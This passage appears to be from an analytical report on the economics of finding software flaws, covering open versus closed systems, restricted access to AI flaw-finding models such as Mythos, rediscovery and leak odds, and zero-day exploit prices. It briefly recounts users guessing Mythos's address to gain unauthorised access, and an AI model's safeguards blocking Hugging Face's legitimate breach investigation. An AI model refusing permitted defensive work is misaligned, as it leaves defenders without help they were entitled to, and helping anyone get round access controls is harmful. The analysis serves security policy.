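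When only two people are searching, a closed system often escapes attention, which counts in its favour. Park and Park's main theorem addresses this by allowing many searchers and many systems of different value. Each searcher has a level of motivation, *z*, and being first to find a flaw in a system of value *V* is worth *z* × *V* to them. At any given level of skill, a searcher chooses a closed system only if *z* is above some cutoff. The cutoff rises as more people join the search, because each has a smaller chance of being first and needs a larger prize to justify the effort. As it rises, malicious people make up a larger share of the searchers above it.

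The theorem holds if malicious searchers have higher rewards on average and are more likely than honest ones to exceed any given level of motivation, with a difference that does not vanish among the most motivated. There must also be enough searchers, and examining an open system must be free. Under these conditions, between any open system and any closed one, an honest searcher is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in the open system, and a malicious searcher is more likely to be the first in the closed one.

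Park and Park calculated how many searchers are enough in a world with one open and one closed system of equal value, where a fifth of the searchers are malicious. If malicious rewards are twice as high on average, the number is between 6 and 28, depending on the cost of the closed system and on how much skill matters. If the averages are 2 and 1.5, it is between 8 and 63. If they are 2 and 1.9, so that the two groups hardly differ, it can reach 4,303. These are cautious upper limits, so fewer searchers may be enough.

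In practice, many people search for flaws, but they are spread thinly across products. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted about 7,200 people and teams outside the vendors who received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. They could choose among the products of thousands of vendors. Many search a popular browser, but there may be nobody searching an obscure hospital device, so the case with two searchers is probably the better guide for that device.

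### When open systems also cost something to examine

The theorem still holds if examining an open system is free for only some of the honest searchers, however few. It is free for people who come across a flaw by accident. For example, a programmer who notices a mistake while reading a library's code to learn how to use it has spent no extra effort finding it. Park and Park cite earlier research that found such accidents fairly common.

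The proof no longer works if everyone has to pay even a little to examine a system. When examination is free, honest searchers with modest motivation always have a system worth searching, and they fill the open ones. If they have to pay, they leave once competition makes their chance of being first too low. As the number of searchers grows, only the most motivated remain in any system, and the mix of honest and malicious people becomes the same everywhere. The open system may then lose its advantage.

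Park and Park expect it to stay safer in practice because, with realistic numbers of searchers, requiring a little effort to search barely changes who examines what. They base this on their approximations and do not prove it. This matters because a serious search through a large open-source program can take weeks, even though anyone can download the code.

The game also ends when somebody finds the flaw, but in an open-source project, an honest searcher who finds it first has only reported it. The theorem does not cover how soon an overworked maintainer will act on the report.

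### From closed systems to restricted AI tools

Park and Park briefly discuss AI, which they expect to bring in more searchers. They think it may also change the rewards for searching. Honest searchers might gain less satisfaction from reporting flaws that nobody has time to fix, while malicious ones might earn more because AI makes exploits cheaper to write, unless a larger supply of exploits lowers their price. Both changes would strengthen their result. But they do not model how AI affects the incentive to search, so any conclusion about restricted AI tools is an inference from their work.

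Withholding a flaw-finding model makes searching harder for all outsiders, and the selection effect suggests that the honest ones will give up first. However, the insiders chosen to use the model can now search with little effort, and the original game includes no such players.

The rule for who is first gives a rough idea of which effect is larger. Suppose that an honest and a malicious outsider each have a weight of 1, and that the AI model raises a searcher's weight to 8. The malicious outsider's chance of being first is then:

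| Who examines the software | Restricted tool, honest outsider stays | Restricted tool, honest outsider gives up | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider and the outsiders | 10% | 11% | 33% |
| Outsiders only | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If an insider is searching, losing the honest outsider hardly matters, and the restriction cuts the malicious outsider's chance of finding the flaw first to a third of what it would be after a general release. If no insider is searching, the restriction does not improve the odds that an honest searcher finds the flaw first, and it lowers them if it drives the honest outsider away. The restriction may still delay discovery, which the rule does not take into account. For example, a malicious searcher who is certain to be first may need a year to find the flaw without the model and a day with it. If the search without the model takes too many resources even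 for malicious outsiders, nobody finds the flaw until a comparable tool becomes available.

A general release also affects closed systems. Live Science's *Claude Mythos explained* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos can write working exploits for software whose source code is unavailable. Such a tool makes closed systems easier to examine, but that doesn't always make them safer. In the case with two searchers, lowering the cost of examination from 4 to 2 nearly doubles the chance that a malicious searcher is first. Honest searchers return only when the cost falls much further. By this reasoning, releasing a moderately good tool to everyone could be more dangerous for closed systems than releasing an excellent one.

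### What independent researchers did in 2026

Mosk used Project Glasswing to study how external researchers behave. The companies that received Mythos Preview began searching their own code with it, while external researchers had to compete using public models. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers from January 2025 to September 2026 and compared them by how much of their 2024 work concerned the code of 13 organisations with early access.

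After the launch, researchers who had worked only on these organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China, and were no less likely to be active in a given month. Honest outsiders seem to have moved to software where they did not have to compete with Mythos. The worst case in the table above, in which only malicious outsiders examine the software that insiders ignore, is therefore less likely.

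The size of the shift is uncertain because part of the decline may continue a trend from 2025 and the estimate depends on a few vendors. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the 13 organisations' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw there every two years. Outsiders as a group kept reporting flaws in that code. The average organisation's internal finds rose from about 4 a month to 32, but external reports also roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Better public models may have brought these newcomers in, though Mosk does not test this.

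The study also can't show where malicious searchers went, because they don't seek credit for the flaws they find. The number of flaws that attackers exploited in the 13 organisations' products did not change significantly relative to other large vendors outside China, but the figures are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

### The argument over access for independent researchers

*Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), published on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, made an early case for wider access. It said that starting with the largest vendors was sensible, because AI models work best on widely used software like the code in their training data, and these vendors could patch it before attackers caught up. But the models are weaker on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, where an attacker who knows the field could get far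 more out of them than Anthropic's engineers can. The article concluded that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community, and that control engineers, medical device specialists and academics should have access too. In the table's terms, these specialists would be insiders for software that otherwise has none.

Independent researchers also wanted access to check Anthropic's claims. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in The Straits Times' *What is Anthropic’s Mythos AI and why was it blocked?* that it was hard to judge the model's importance without more hands-on testing. Schneier on Security pointed out that Anthropic had reported how often contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model raised false alarms.

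The main argument for restricting access is that it gives the industry time to repair flaws. The software developer Willison (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the industry needed a head start, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Access is also harder to control when more people have it. The Straits Times reported that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos in April, when only chosen partners were supposed to have it.

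Some critics doubt that withholding one model stops many attackers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes an AI model that recovered all nine bugs in a test when guided by software built for the purpose, and none on its own. Defenders of restrictions can reply that building this software took months of expert work, which a typical attacker could not do. According to the paper, the gap between nine and none still shows how much depends on the surrounding software, which restricting the model does not affect. Both points fit Park and Park's game, in which a higher cost deters ordinary attackers and has the least effect on the most motivated.

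*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) favours a middle course between access for a small closed group and general release, in which the developer checks who defenders are and monitors what they do. Its example is Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI planned to extend to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's three tiers for security professionals follow a similar idea. However, OpenAI limits its strongest tools to fewer people. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported in September that only a limited group of testers would get the full power of its new model, Astra.

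If the checks worked perfectly, verified access would reverse the selection effect. With two searchers, suppose that examining the closed system takes honest searchers no effort but still takes malicious ones 2 units. An honest searcher is then the first to find a flaw in the closed system 75% of the time, and a malicious one never is. But malicious searchers turn to the open system, where they are first 30% of the time. Verified access would therefore protect the closed system much better than it protects software as a whole, unless honest searchers also used the tool to search open systems more thoroughly.

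In practice, access checks make mistakes, and much of the harm falls on honest people. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an OpenAI agent broke into its systems, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The company instead used an open-weight model, which anyone, including an attacker, can download and run without the developer's permission.

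A government can also restrict access on grounds that have little to do with users' honesty. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by shutting off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer, according to The Straits Times. Within days, security experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. They objected that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The order shut out honest researchers along with everyone else, while attackers who had never depended on Anthropic's permission could keep using their existing tools.

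## How long a flaw stays secret: rediscovery and leaks

Restricting knowledge of a flaw, or access to a tool that finds flaws, helps only until outsiders learn of the flaws. Someone outside the chosen group may find the same flaw independently, which researchers call rediscovery, or someone inside may leak it through carelessness or for money. The original finder often can't tell that either has happened.

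### The chance that someone else finds it

Suppose that other people find a given flaw at an average rate of r times a year, and that the chance is the same every day. The probability that at least one of them finds it within T years is then

1 − exp(−rT).

At r = 0.1, others would take ten years on average to find the flaw, and the risk that they find it during a 90-day protected period is about 2%. At r = 2, they would take six months on average, and the risk over 90 days is about 39%. Cutting the period to 30 days would lower that risk to 15%.

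In *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, Nizovtsev and Thursby calculate the rediscovery rate, r, by multiplying the number of people searching by the rate at which each one finds the flaw. If a thousand people would each need 10,000 years on average to find it, r is 0.1 per year. An AI model can bring in more searchers or make each one faster. If these effects combined to multiply the rate by twenty, r would rise to 2 per year.

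### Rescorla's argument for saying nothing

A low enough rate would make it better not to report flaws at all, as Rescorla (2005) argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* If the finder tells the vendor, the resulting patch also helps attackers go after users who have not installed it. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the finder says nothing and nobody else ever finds the flaw, there is no cost. If an attacker does find it, users suffer a period of private attacks, which cost C_priv, and then the public attacks as well once somebody notices. With p as the chance of rediscovery, reporting the flaw lowers the expected cost only if

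p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

For example, if private attacks cost half as much as public ones, p has to be more than two-thirds.

To estimate p, Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a public American catalogue of flaws. He dated each flaw from the release of the earliest affected version and calculated its age at publication. After he removed entries with errors or gaps, 1,391 flaws remained. The curve he fitted to their ages has the same form as the formula above, with an average wait of 48.6 months, or r of about 0.25. That gives a 6% chance of discovery within 90 days and 22% within a year. Half of the flaws would be discovered within about 2.8 years, although the paper gives two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another.

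Rescorla thought even this estimate was probably too high. He found no clear decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws as each system aged when he looked separately at Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If the supply of flaws isn't shrinking, it may be so large that two people will hardly ever find the same one. In that case, p is close to zero and reporting a flaw only helps attackers.

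Rescorla also considered the case where the supply of flaws shrinks slowly and someone eventually finds every one. Not reporting a flaw then delays the damage by about four years on average, and economists give later harm less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more harm than discovery by an honest researcher. That threshold rises to 52% at a discount rate of 12%. Rescorla doubted that the difference was so large, because administrators would soon notice a considerable number of attacks.

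This conclusion depends heavily on r. At r = 2, saying nothing postpones the damage by only six months, and the same calculation gives thresholds of about 1.5% and 6%. Even a short period of private attacks could then justify reporting.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment replied that different people do find the same flaws. He found that Microsoft had credited more than one finder for just under 8% of the flaws in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. He also found signs that the supply of flaws in OpenBSD was shrinking. When he and Stuart Schechter later studied a larger data set, they found that the decline began later and was slower than he had first predicted, but he kept his general conclusion.

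Another weak point is Rescorla's assumption that researchers find flaws in random order. He acknowledged that if they found them in a fixed order, a second researcher would soon find the same flaw as the first. Something like this seems to have happened with Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Nobody reported it for years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other.

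### Why the 2017 estimates differ

Two studies published in 2017 measured rediscovery more directly, with very different results. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the American research organisation RAND studied flaws that the finders had kept secret. RAND had obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. After one year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of these flaws. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but about a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

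No single value of r fits such a wide spread. A constant rate that gives 5.7% in the first year would give 56% after 14 years, but CyberScoop reported that RAND found only 40%. One explanation is that the easy flaws are soon found, leaving the harder ones. A finder can't readily tell which kind they have. According to The Intercept (2017), flaws were no more likely to be short-lived if they were severe or if they were in more widely available programs.

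Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted flaws that two or more separate parties had reported to the same vendor or project. They collected 2,679 records from Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all for flaws of high or critical severity. Of these, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate. The share ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher figures for Chrome and Firefox. The researchers then checked the Chrome records by hand and removed duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

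| Estimate | Found again within about 90 days | Found again within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla, from the fitted curve | 6% | 22% |
| Ablon and Bogart | under 1% | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

These figures measure different events. Rescorla estimated how soon anyone finds a flaw for the first time and used this as an upper limit on rediscovery. Herr and colleagues counted second reports, from anyone, of flaws in popular open-source products whose vendors often pay for reports. RAND measured how often the public found flaws from one private collection, which was meant to resemble what a sophisticated state might hold. About 60% of those flaws were in closed-source software, and exact dates were available for only about 127 of them. People who build exploits for attacks may also look for different flaws than people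 who report bugs for a reward.

The studies also differed in their opportunities to observe a second discovery. Once a vendor has released a patch, people gain little by reporting the flaw again, so duplicate reports stop even if people keep finding it. This may be why the figures for Chrome and Android barely rise after three months. Poor records hide other cases. For example, Heartbleed is missing from the OpenSSL duplicates because the project credited only one of the flaw's two finders. For these reasons, Herr and colleagues thought they had probably underestimated the rediscovery rate.

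Neither study could detect a second finder who also kept the flaw secret, which is the case that matters most to users. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Chrome and Firefox, the value of a report depends partly on the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw before another honest finder reported it. A count of duplicates is only indirect evidence of that chance.

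For a flaw in its protected period, the Chrome and Android figures are probably the better guide, because honest researchers are searching the same products at the same time. Of the Android flaws, 13.9% had a second report within a month, which corresponds to r of about 1.8. A rate near 2 was therefore possible in popular software even before AI models could find flaws in bulk. The RAND figures are more relevant to someone who wants to keep a flaw secret for years.

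A low rediscovery rate does not settle whether keeping a flaw secret is wise. The conference slides that RAND presented with Herr and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the low rate. Flaws may be so numerous that people seldom find the same one, in which case disclosing one may protect users only a little. Or flaws may be hard to find, in which case an outsider is unlikely to find the one kept secret.

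### Signs that AI raises the rate

The clearest sign of rediscovery from 2026 comes from the developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. Their August release notes (OpenSSH, 2026) reported several cases in which AI tools identified a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently. The team concluded that attackers who don't report bugs could probably find them too, so it stopped saving fixes for the next planned release and began to release more often. It repeated the observation in November, according to Hackaday (2026).

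Maintainers are well placed to notice rediscovery because they receive both reports. But the OpenSSH team gave no count and did not say how far apart the two discoveries were or whether the second researcher had also used AI. There is also no earlier figure for comparison. Herr and colleagues considered including OpenSSH in 2017 but left it out because its records were too limited.

The Dirty Frag embargo supports the same conclusion. Outsiders broke it within hours by publishing the same class of flaw, although even at r = 2 the formula gives less than a 3% chance of rediscovery within the planned five days. One such case could be bad luck, but it could also mean that discoveries come in clusters. If many people run similar models on the same code, one discovery suggests that others may soon follow, and the formula understates the risk because it assumes a constant daily chance.

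Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has found marks some as duplicates, but their number is hard to interpret. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates by 2 November, or 4.4% of the total, though a table in the same article gives 1,670. On 8 September there had been two. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the article, had warned that the longer findings waited, the more likely someone else was to find and fix them first, and he took the increase as confirmation.

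The increase from two to more than 1,600 in eight weeks probably reflects record-keeping more than discovery. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so it may have marked several months' duplicates at once. The duplicate label also doesn't show who found the flaw first. Some duplicates may be flaws that the maintainer already knew about, and others may have the same cause as another of Anthropic's own findings, much like the automatic duplicates in the Chrome records.

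The estimated rate also depends on which total the duplicates are divided by. If the average finding had been in the ledger for about four months, 4.4% would correspond to r of about 0.13, which is lower than Rescorla's estimate from 2003 data. But Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by then, and a maintainer can't recognise a duplicate of a flaw nobody has reported. If all the duplicates came from that group, they would make up about a third of it. The count therefore fits both a slow rate and a very fast one, and it excludes rediscovery by attackers. OpenSSH's statement is better evidence that AI has made rediscovery more common, even though it gives no number.

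### How the risk of a leak grows with the group

A secret can also get out through the people who share it. If each of n insiders has a probability p of leaking it, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Even a group of trustworthy people is likely to leak a secret if it is large enough. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 insiders and 87% with 200. To keep it at 10% with 200 insiders, each could have only about a 0.05% chance of leaking. In practice the risks differ from person to person, and one careless contractor may add more risk than a hundred careful engineers.

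Outsiders can rediscover a flaw whether or not an insider leaks it, so the two risks combine. The next table shows the chance that an outsider rediscovers the flaw or an insider leaks it within 90 days, assuming each insider has a 1% chance of leaking it in that time.

| Number of insiders | Slow rediscovery (r = 0.1) | Fast rediscovery (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 42% |
| 50 | 41% | 63% |
| 200 | 87% | 92% |

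When rediscovery is slow, nearly all of the danger comes from insiders leaking the flaw, so a small group keeps the secret much better than a large one. When rediscovery is fast, the secret gets out 42% of the time even if only five people know it, and a larger group may be safer if it repairs the flaw sooner. Suppose that 50 insiders can finish the repair in 30 days, while five would need 90, and that each insider's chance of leaking falls in proportion to the time. Moving from the smaller group to the larger one then raises the risk of losing the secret from 7% to 16% if rediscovery is slow, but lowers it from 42% to 28% if rediscovery is fast.

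Such a gain requires insiders who can help with the repair, which the users in Nizovtsev and Thursby's study cannot do. In their basic model, an honest user who finds a flaw always tells the vendor and may also publish it. Publication exposes everyone to attack but forces the vendor to patch. If the user doesn't publish, the flaw stays open until somebody else finds it, and that person may be an attacker. Nizovtsev and Thursby also considered letting users share the flaw within a closed coalition. They found, preliminarily, that such coalitions have a positive effect only under fairly restrictive conditions.

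One likely reason is that members can protect themselves while the vendor, facing fewer complaints, leaves everyone else exposed. Research on joint ventures points to free-riding as another problem, since each member would like to receive the others' findings without looking for any itself. There is also disagreement about who gains most. In studies of technology-sharing cartels it is small firms, but in a model of the American centres for sharing security information, the benefit grows with a firm's size. Project Glasswing has an advantage over a coalition of users because many of its members are vendors that can fix their own code.

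### Meltdown and Spectre

The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre shows how long a large group can keep a flaw secret, and how repairing the flaw can reveal it. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the processor flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies needed help from large cloud providers and makers of operating systems, and the group agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Meanwhile, teams at Graz University of Technology and the German firm Cyberus Technology independently found Meltdown, and Paul Kocher and several academics independently found Spectre. These researchers cooperated with the vendors, so their discoveries did not end the embargo.

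Linux developers, however, do most of their work in public. Outsiders noticed that they were rushing a large change to how the kernel protects its memory, without a convincing explanation. In late December an AMD engineer, arguing that his company's chips didn't need the change, described the kind of memory access it was meant to stop. The Register reported on 2 January that Intel processors had a serious flaw, and the companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned.

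The secret had lasted seven months, far better than the formula would suggest for a group of that size with a 1% risk each. But the developers of OpenBSD and many smaller cloud providers were not in the group and could begin repairs only after the news broke. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers about the flaws before it told the American government. Security researchers worried that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws that way, although the newspaper found no evidence of misuse.

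### The SharePoint attacks

A suspected leak in 2025 did far more damage. That May, at a hacking contest in Berlin, a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, passed the details to Microsoft. Through a partner programme, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said that Microsoft told partners about the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July.

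Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July, a day before it released the patches. The patches were incomplete, and attackers who got around them broke into hundreds of organisations that month. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of which it linked to the Chinese state. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether details of the flaws had leaked through its partner programme.

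The timing suggests a leak, but nobody has publicly proved one. The contest had shown in May that such an attack was possible, so skilled attackers knew where to look and had seven weeks to find the flaws themselves. Outsiders can't tell that kind of rediscovery from a leak. In August 2025, Microsoft nevertheless stopped sending demonstration code to partners in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, and gave them a written description instead.

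### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Access to a tool can also leak, as happened with Mythos Preview in April 2026. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, citing a Bloomberg report, said a group of people interested in unreleased AI models was using Mythos regularly without authorisation. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work for another company. The group guessed the model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models and from details exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company.

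The group said it only wanted to test the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond one outside supplier's systems. If both statements are true, the incident did little harm. But it shows that a count of partner organisations understates n, because contractors and suppliers may also have access, and each partner has many employees.

A leaked tool could be worse than a leaked flaw because people can use it to find flaws that nobody has reported yet. But as far as is known, the group never had a copy of the model, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

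### Laws that require reports to governments

Some insiders learn of a flaw because the law requires companies to report it to them. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that provide network products to report flaws in them, including unpatched ones, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also restrict publication before a fix is ready and forbid finders from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor.

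Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that reports pass from the ministry's database to an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. A vendor with business in China therefore has to assume that an organisation with an interest in exploiting the flaw may learn about it two days later, while a patch may take months to write.

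The Chinese government has pressed companies to report flaws to it promptly. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed normal coordinated disclosure by reporting Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used open-source software, to the project's maintainers. A government ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not told the government quickly enough.

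The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower duty, in force since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product only when it learns that attackers are actively exploiting it. It must then send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally shares them with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but it can delay this for security reasons.

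While the law was a draft, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that it would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. They feared that intruders would try to steal the list and that governments might use it for spying. If all 27 national teams and ENISA received a report, and each had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 25%. However, the European duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so a leak would reveal less, and an early warning can help defenders look for attacks. The Chinese rule also covers flaws that no attacker has found.

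## Exclusive sale of zero-day flaws and government stockpiles

Most people who share a secret flaw under coordinated disclosure want the vendor to fix it. Someone who buys a zero-day flaw to break into other people's systems wants it to stay open, because it loses most of its value once users install a patch. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw and keeps it for spying has the same interest. Both tell as few people as possible about the flaw and set no date for telling the vendor.

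### Sellers, brokers and buyers

Independent researchers, small specialist firms and occasionally thieves sell exploits to brokers, who resell them, mostly to governments and to companies that make spyware. According to SecurityWeek, brokers such as the Russian firm Operation Zero typically do so without informing the software's vendor.

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) reports the terms that Maor Shwartz, a former broker, disclosed at a conference in 2019. His firm took a commission of 17% from companies and 15% from governments. The buyer paid nothing in advance. It paid part of the price after spending about two weeks checking that the exploit worked, and the rest over three to six months.

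Instalments protect the buyer if the flaw is fixed soon after the sale. Andy Greenberg reported in Forbes in 2012 that some buyers made each later payment only if the vendor had still not patched the flaw. The Italian spyware company Hacking Team, whose internal emails leaked in 2015, also paid in instalments. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists an Adobe Flash exploit that the company bought for $45,000, with half due first and the rest in two monthly payments. Under the terms Greenberg described, the seller loses money if the vendor learns of the flaw and patches it, so both seller and buyer have a reason to keep it secret.

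A recent criminal case shows how much exclusivity can be worth. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. From 2022 to 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, which Uren (2025) identifies as Operation Zero. His contracts were worth up to $4 million and included periodic payments for follow-on support, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in Washington (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). He received $1.3 million. His employer lost $35 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. The American government later sanctioned the broker, CyberScoop reported.

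Some brokers publish the prices they offer. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares the prices offered by Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative. TrendAI, which is part of Trend Micro, runs the initiative.

| Target | Crowdfense's offer | Pwn2Own prize |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | $5–7 million | $150,000–250,000 |
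| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $85,000–200,000 |
| Complete control of a Windows machine, starting from an ordinary account | $100,000 | $30,000–90,000 |
| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000–25,000 |

The highest advertised prices are for a full chain, a set of exploits that together take over a device, often without the owner touching anything. In 2025 a new company, Advanced Security Solutions, offered up to $20 million for tools that could break into any smartphone, according to *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools*. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* estimates that brokers have usually paid 30–70% of the maximums they advertise.

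### What an exclusive flaw is worth

Suppose that a flaw brings its holder benefits worth v a year until someone fixes it or finds it independently, which happens at an average rate of d times a year. The chance that it is still useful after t years is exp(−dt). The holder also values later benefits less than immediate ones, at a discount rate of r a year. (In the formulas for rediscovery, r had a different meaning. Here rediscovery is part of d.) Adding up the benefits over all future years gives the most that a buyer should pay:

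∫ v × exp(−rt) × exp(−dt) dt = v/(r + d).

With v at $1 million and r at 0.1, the value depends on d as follows:

| d | Average useful life | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6.7 years | $4 million |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | $2 million |
| 1 | 1 year | $0.91 million |
| 2 | 6 months | $0.48 million |
| 12 | 1 month | $0.08 million |

The first row is close to the average life RAND found for its private collection of exploits. A buyer would pay a finder up to $4 million for such a flaw and lose that amount if the vendor patched it the next day.

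A bug bounty competes with that offer. Ellis notes that Apple pays up to $2 million for a full exploit chain. The buyer can pay twice as much as Apple for a long-lived flaw, but if the flaw will probably last six months, Apple's bounty is worth four times the buyer's best offer. The two offers are equal when the flaw's average life is two and a half years, or about three if the seller pays a 15% commission.

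Payment in instalments makes a flaw's short life worse for the seller. Under Hacking Team's schedule, payments stop when the flaw dies, so a seller can expect to collect 99% of the agreed price at d = 0.15 but only 89% at d = 2. Some researchers would take a bounty anyway, because it is legal, comes with public credit and doesn't help anyone spy on dissidents.

Cheap AI discovery should therefore raise d and lower what exclusive buyers can pay, which should lead more people to report flaws. If d rises from 0.15 to 2, the value falls by 88%. Competition among sellers could push prices even lower, towards the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw.

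### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The cost of finding some flaws has fallen sharply. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026) reports that researchers spent about $20 for each serious flaw they found in WordPress plugins, which are small add-ons for websites. One of the researchers, Steven Yu, warned that better code might cost far more to search. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the cost of finding one critical flaw in V8, the engine that runs scripts in Chrome, fell from $43 in July 2026 to $4 in September. Xint sells flaw-finding tools, and its test used a flaw that it already knew about. Hackaday reported that each working exploit that gives complete control of a Linux machine cost OpenAI about $1,279, far less than the $100,000 that Crowdfense offers.

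Advertised prices for zero-day exploits have not fallen. Crowdfense raised its best offer for an iPhone exploit from $3 million in 2018 to $7 million in 2024. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for iPhone and Android exploits in 2023, and Advanced Security Solutions offered the same maximum two years later. Prices on the criminal market were steady in August 2026, according to CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026), which reports research by the Russian security company Bi.Zone. Zero-day exploits against corporate equipment started at $50,000 and could exceed $100,000. According to Bi.Zone, prices held steady because well-known AI tools still could not produce a finished exploit, so attackers had to keep buying from specialists.

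Published price lists may be out of date. Crowdfense's dates from 2024, and Operation Zero's chief executive said in 2023 that rivals were probably paying more than their lists suggested. But listed prices can also fall. In 2019 the broker Zerodium cut its price for iPhone exploits by $500,000, according to CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019).

Alternatively, AI may have made easy flaws worthless without shortening the lives of the hardest ones. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that everyone who asks the same public model finds the same flaws, so buyers pay more for the few that it misses. His company sells a system for finding such flaws, which gives him a reason to favour this account. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), whose firm works in the same market as the exploit sellers, thinks that popular targets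 have changed too. She uses "half-day" for a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, in code that AI models are constantly searching. Buyers must assume that it will not last and that a rival may already have it.

Criminal advertisements give a rough idea of how long flaws now last. Bi.Zone was able to search for public descriptions of 70% of the zero-day exploits advertised from January to October 2026, and 77% of those had none by November, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). If the advertisements were five months old on average, d is about 0.6, which corresponds to a life of a year and a half. The true d may be higher, because fraudulent advertisements for flaws that don't exist can never be matched. At d = 0.6, the flaw in the table would be worth $1.4 million, well below $4 million but three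 times its value at d = 2.

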